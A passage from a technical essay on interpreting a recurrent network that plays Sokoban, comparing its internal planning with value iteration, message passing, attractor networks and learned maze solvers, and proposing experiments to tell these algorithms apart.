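Such a shift cannot account for the inhibition between directions. In the linear form, a larger $z$ anywhere can only raise $z$ elsewhere, so no weight is negative. In the network, a strong "down" lowers "right" at the same square. Taufeeque and colleagues measured these weights in copies of the network saved at different points in training. During the first 10 million moves, the weights within and between directions stayed close to zero. By 19 million moves, less than 1% of the way through training, channels for the same direction strengthened one another and channels for different directions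 inhibited one another. Both effects kept growing, reaching average weights of about 0.5 within a direction and −0.2 between directions.

The evidence from the four other trained networks is weaker. The researchers report the pattern in most of them, and they describe the weights between directions as either negative or just weaker than those within a direction. The linear form might therefore fit one of those networks better than it fits the main one.

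The two procedures also treat alternative routes in opposite ways. Todorov's agent benefits from several good routes because it can leave more to chance and use less control, so $z$ is higher where there are more of them. On the level with two equally good routes around a rectangle, the network deleted one.

### Messages from both ends

Another way to plan is to treat the route as something unknown and ask which squares it probably crosses, given where it starts and ends. Probability theory has a standard method for this, which passes messages in both directions along a chain. A forward message $f$ starts at the box, and a backward message $b$ starts at the target:

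$$f(s) \leftarrow \sum_{s'} w\, f(s'), \qquad b(s) \leftarrow \sum_{s'} w\, b(s'), \qquad m(s) \propto f(s)\, b(s).$$

The sums run over neighbouring squares, and the product $m(s)$ measures how much of the total weight of all routes passes through $s$. The backward message is the same kind of quantity as Todorov's $z$. Linearly solvable control has a duality with Bayesian inference, according to an overview that Todorov co-wrote.

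This method explains two things about the network that value iteration does not. It extends plans from both ends, and it removes the weight from any square that a wall cuts off from either end, which matches how the network's negative activation behaves in the backtrack level.

However, it makes a prediction on the 3×3 grid that the kernels seem to contradict. Four of the six shortest routes pass through the centre square and only one through each of the two free corners, so the centre gets four times the weight of a corner. In the worked example of the extension kernels, the stronger route went through the corner, because linear kernels are stronger than turn kernels. A turn penalty could reverse the prediction, since the routes through the corners have only one turn, but it would have to multiply a route's weight by less than about 0.37 for every turn. The agent's extra moves would justify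 a much milder factor of two-thirds.

The method must also keep $f$ and $b$ apart until it multiplies them. The network holds forward and backward pieces in the same channels, but its gates multiply their inputs, so one gate could receive the forward signal and another the backward signal. The averaged kernels that Taufeeque and colleagues display combine all four gates, so finding such an arrangement would require analyzing each gate separately.

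### Attractor networks

Neuroscientists use attractor networks to model memory and decisions. Each unit $i$ has an activation $a_i$, and the units repeatedly update one another:

$$a_i \leftarrow \phi\Big(\sum_j W_{ij}\, a_j + b_i\Big).$$

$\phi$ is a squashing function and $b_i$ is an external input. The activations move towards a stable pattern, called an attractor, of which a network can have many. In a network used for planning, each unit can stand for a push from a particular square. The weights are positive between pushes that can follow each other and negative between pushes that exclude each other. A complete route is then a stable pattern, because its pushes reinforce one another.

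This description fits the Sokoban network well. It allows for inhibition between directions, explains why the starting state matters, and involves no step cost. In the classic version of these networks, the weights are symmetric, so that $W_{ij} = W_{ji}$. The Sokoban network's forward and backward extension kernels are such a pair, since "right" at one square supports "right" at the next and vice versa. Symmetry would require the two kernels to be equally strong, which researchers could check.

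The term "attractor network" is too broad a description of the network. Value iteration also settles into a stable pattern, although it has only one for each level. The term therefore doesn't explain why the network's stable patterns tend to be good plans.

| Procedure | Turn weights, compared with straight ones | Directions at one square | Same result from any start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | Equal, unless turns cost extra | The largest number passes on | Yes |
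| Breadth-first search | Equal | The first to arrive stays | No |
| Linear Bellman form | Equal, unless turns cost extra | All add up | Yes |
| Messages from both ends | Equal, unless turns cost extra | All add up | Yes |
| Attractor network | Free to differ | Inhibit each other | No |
| Sokoban network | Weaker | Inhibit each other | No, on the one level tested |

### Planners that dropped the maximum

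Lee and colleagues tested whether the special structure of the value iteration network helps it plan. They replaced its maximum with an LSTM update, the same kind of gated update that the Sokoban network uses, and called the result a Gated Path Planning Network. They trained both designs to give the best move at every square of a maze.

On 15×15 mazes with moves in four directions, the best value iteration network trained on 25,000 mazes found a shortest route from 93.9% of squares, and the best gated network from 99.2%. The gap grew with only 10,000 training mazes, where the scores were 90.3% and 97.8%, although the researchers had expected the value iteration network's built-in structure to help most when data was scarce. They suggest that this network may simply be harder to train, since its results varied widely from one pass over the data to the next and depended on the random starting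 weights.

A network can therefore learn to point towards the goal from every square without taking a maximum. The experiment did not examine whether the gated network's internal numbers still behaved like values. Zhao and colleagues built a version of it with convolutions throughout and kept the letter $V$ for its hidden state, although nothing in the update makes that state a value. They point out that a planner that runs until it converges forgets its starting state, so it has to receive the map again at every step. The Sokoban network does not always forget its starting state.

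### A maze solver that fills dead ends

*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran et al., 2024) tested directly whether recurrent networks had learned a known algorithm. One of the networks, DT-Net, was trained only on 9×9 mazes. With 3,000 iterations, it solved all 100 test mazes of each size, up to 99×99.

The training mazes had no loops, and the researchers suspected that the network had learned dead-end filling, which blocks off dead ends one square at a time until only the route from start to target remains. This method repeats a local step but computes no values. It fails on mazes with loops, because a loop has no dead end to fill, whereas value iteration would still find a shortest route. Researchers can therefore use mazes with loops to distinguish the two methods.

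Knutson and colleagues ran dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes, many of them with loops, and compared its output with the network's. The outputs agreed in 98.8% of cases, including some where both were wrong. Shared errors are stronger evidence of a shared algorithm than shared correct answers, since any good maze solver gives the right answer on an easy maze.

In training, the start of the maze was always a dead end. When the researchers also tested mazes where the start had several open neighbours, the network's accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling would have solved them too. They concluded that the network had learned the algorithm only approximately.

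They distinguish this agreement in outputs from a stronger form, in which the intermediate steps also match. Comparing those steps may be difficult because DT-Net's internal state usually did not settle. On 59×59 mazes, it ended up alternating between two points in 98 of 100 cases, even though its answers were right. A map from activations to value iteration's values would have to ignore this cycle, since those values stop changing. A second network always settled but made more mistakes on large mazes.

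Training on a few mazes with loops made the networks much better at loops but worse at mazes larger than those in training, and the researchers could no longer identify a clear algorithm. *NeuralSolver* (2024) describes another recurrent maze solver that also appears to work inwards from dead ends. The evidence for this is pictures of where the network's state changes, which is weaker than a comparison over many mazes.

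### A network trained to imitate value iteration

Deac and colleagues took the opposite approach and built a planner, XLVIN, around a module trained to imitate value iteration. To train this module, called the executor, they generated artificial decision problems, ran value iteration on them, and trained it to predict each table of values from the one before. They then froze the executor and trained the rest of the planner by reinforcement learning.

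A linear regression was fitted to test whether the planner still followed value iteration. It predicted the exact values in 8×8 mazes that the planner had not trained on, using the planner's internal state. The regression explained almost all of the variation in these values after the executor had run, but it already explained about 85% before the executor ran.

The second number shows that a high score on the same test would mean little for the Sokoban network without a baseline, such as the same regression on the encoded picture alone. A regression can predict values well from a state in which no planning has taken place, because a good description of a position already contains a lot of information about its value.

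Deac and colleagues also added random noise to the numbers that value iteration received, and to the much larger sets of numbers that its imitation, the executor, received. Value iteration chose better actions without noise, but the executor soon overtook it as the noise grew. This is one reason a trained network might spread its information over many channels even if it did something like value iteration.

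### When several algorithms fit

A network could pass tests for both value iteration and a rival algorithm. Breadth-first search and value iteration agree when every step has the same penalty. When $\rho$ is large, the linear Bellman form finds the same path lengths as value iteration, and a logarithm turns one set of numbers into the other. A map that can include a logarithm could therefore match the same activations to both. On levels where the algorithms agree, the question of which one the network runs has no answer.

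The useful levels are those on which the candidate algorithms disagree, so more data from levels where they agree would not help. Useful measurements include intermediate steps and mistakes. The levels also have to vary features that were constant in training, as the starts of Knutson's mazes were.

### Four experiments

Single-box levels are the best place to begin because exact value iteration takes little compute on them. In an open 8×8 area, the box and the agent have only 64 × 63 = 4,032 arrangements, so the researchers could calculate the true value of every push, accounting for the agent's walks.

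**Unequal walking distances.** The trained network already encounters box routes that require different amounts of walking, because the agent has to get around the box. Suppose a box has two routes to the target, each with six pushes and one turn. Getting around the box takes two extra moves on one route and 12 on the other, where a wall is in the way. The routes' values differ by about 1 before discounting, but both paths take the same number of extensions to connect. A network that ranks pushes by value should choose the route with the shorter walk. A network that keeps the first path to connect should favor neither route, apart from its biases between directions, which researchers could cancel by rotating and reflecting each level.

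Researchers could also train a new network on levels where some coloured squares carry a penalty of 1 instead of 0.1. A 7-square route with three such squares would have a total penalty of 3.4, compared with 0.9 for a 9-square route with none. If the network learned to prefer the longer route, it would be important to see how. Its activations might be weaker on high-penalty squares, as values would be, or they might spread more slowly there, so that the longer route still connected first. In the second case, the network would account for the penalties without storing any values.

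**Regression on exact values.** The researchers could then predict each box-movement activation from the exact Q-value of the same push. To separate value from commitment to a plan, the regression should include whether the agent later makes the push and how soon. Pushes on the plan and pushes far from it would be especially informative. The values of pushes on the plan differ between levels, and an activation that measures value should vary with them. Pushes far from the plan also have exact values, but representing a completed route requires no activation for them.

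The regression could also be run at every tick of the network, because the algorithms' temporary errors distinguish them better than their final values do. In value iteration starting from zero, the values of squares that the reward hasn't reached yet fall slightly with every backup. Breadth-first search leaves those squares empty, and the linear form, if it starts at 1 everywhere, multiplies their values down towards zero.

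**A reward changed in mid-plan.** The network's input is an image that doesn't show the rewards, so this experiment also needs new training, with targets coloured by reward. One target is four pushes from the box and worth 1, and another is nine pushes away and worth 5. With a penalty of 0.1 per push and no discount, their routes are worth 0.6 and 4.1, so the box should go to the far target. Once the plan has settled, the near target's colour changes to make it worth 5 as well. Value iteration raises the near route's value to 4.6 and switches to it after four backups, whatever the earlier plan was. In a network with strong inhibition, the established route could keep the better one from forming.

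Lowering a reward reverses the contrast. Outdated estimates in value iteration fall only a little with each backup, as they do in the area sealed off by a new wall, so value iteration responds faster to improvements than to losses. When Bush and colleagues added and removed walls during play, their network's plans seemed to respond faster to losses, but ten hand-made examples are too few to be sure.

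The most direct test copies activations from one level into another. In the first level, the box can go left, on a route of nine pushes, or right, on a route of six. With the training rewards, these routes are worth about 7.8 and 8.9. In the second level, the first square on the left route is only two pushes from the target, in the same direction as before. The test copies the activations at that square into the first level and holds them there for several ticks, because value iteration would otherwise overwrite the change at the next backup.

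If the activations measure value, the left route should now look like a route of three pushes, worth about 10.1, and the network should switch to it. If they only mark which way the box should go, nothing should change, since the copied square gives the same direction as the original. The network might also switch routes for a reason unrelated to reward, because the copied activation could be stronger simply from the plan in the second level being closer to completion. To rule this out, the researchers would need pairs of levels in which the activations had equally long to settle, and a control in which they copied from a square with the same value but a different distance to the target.
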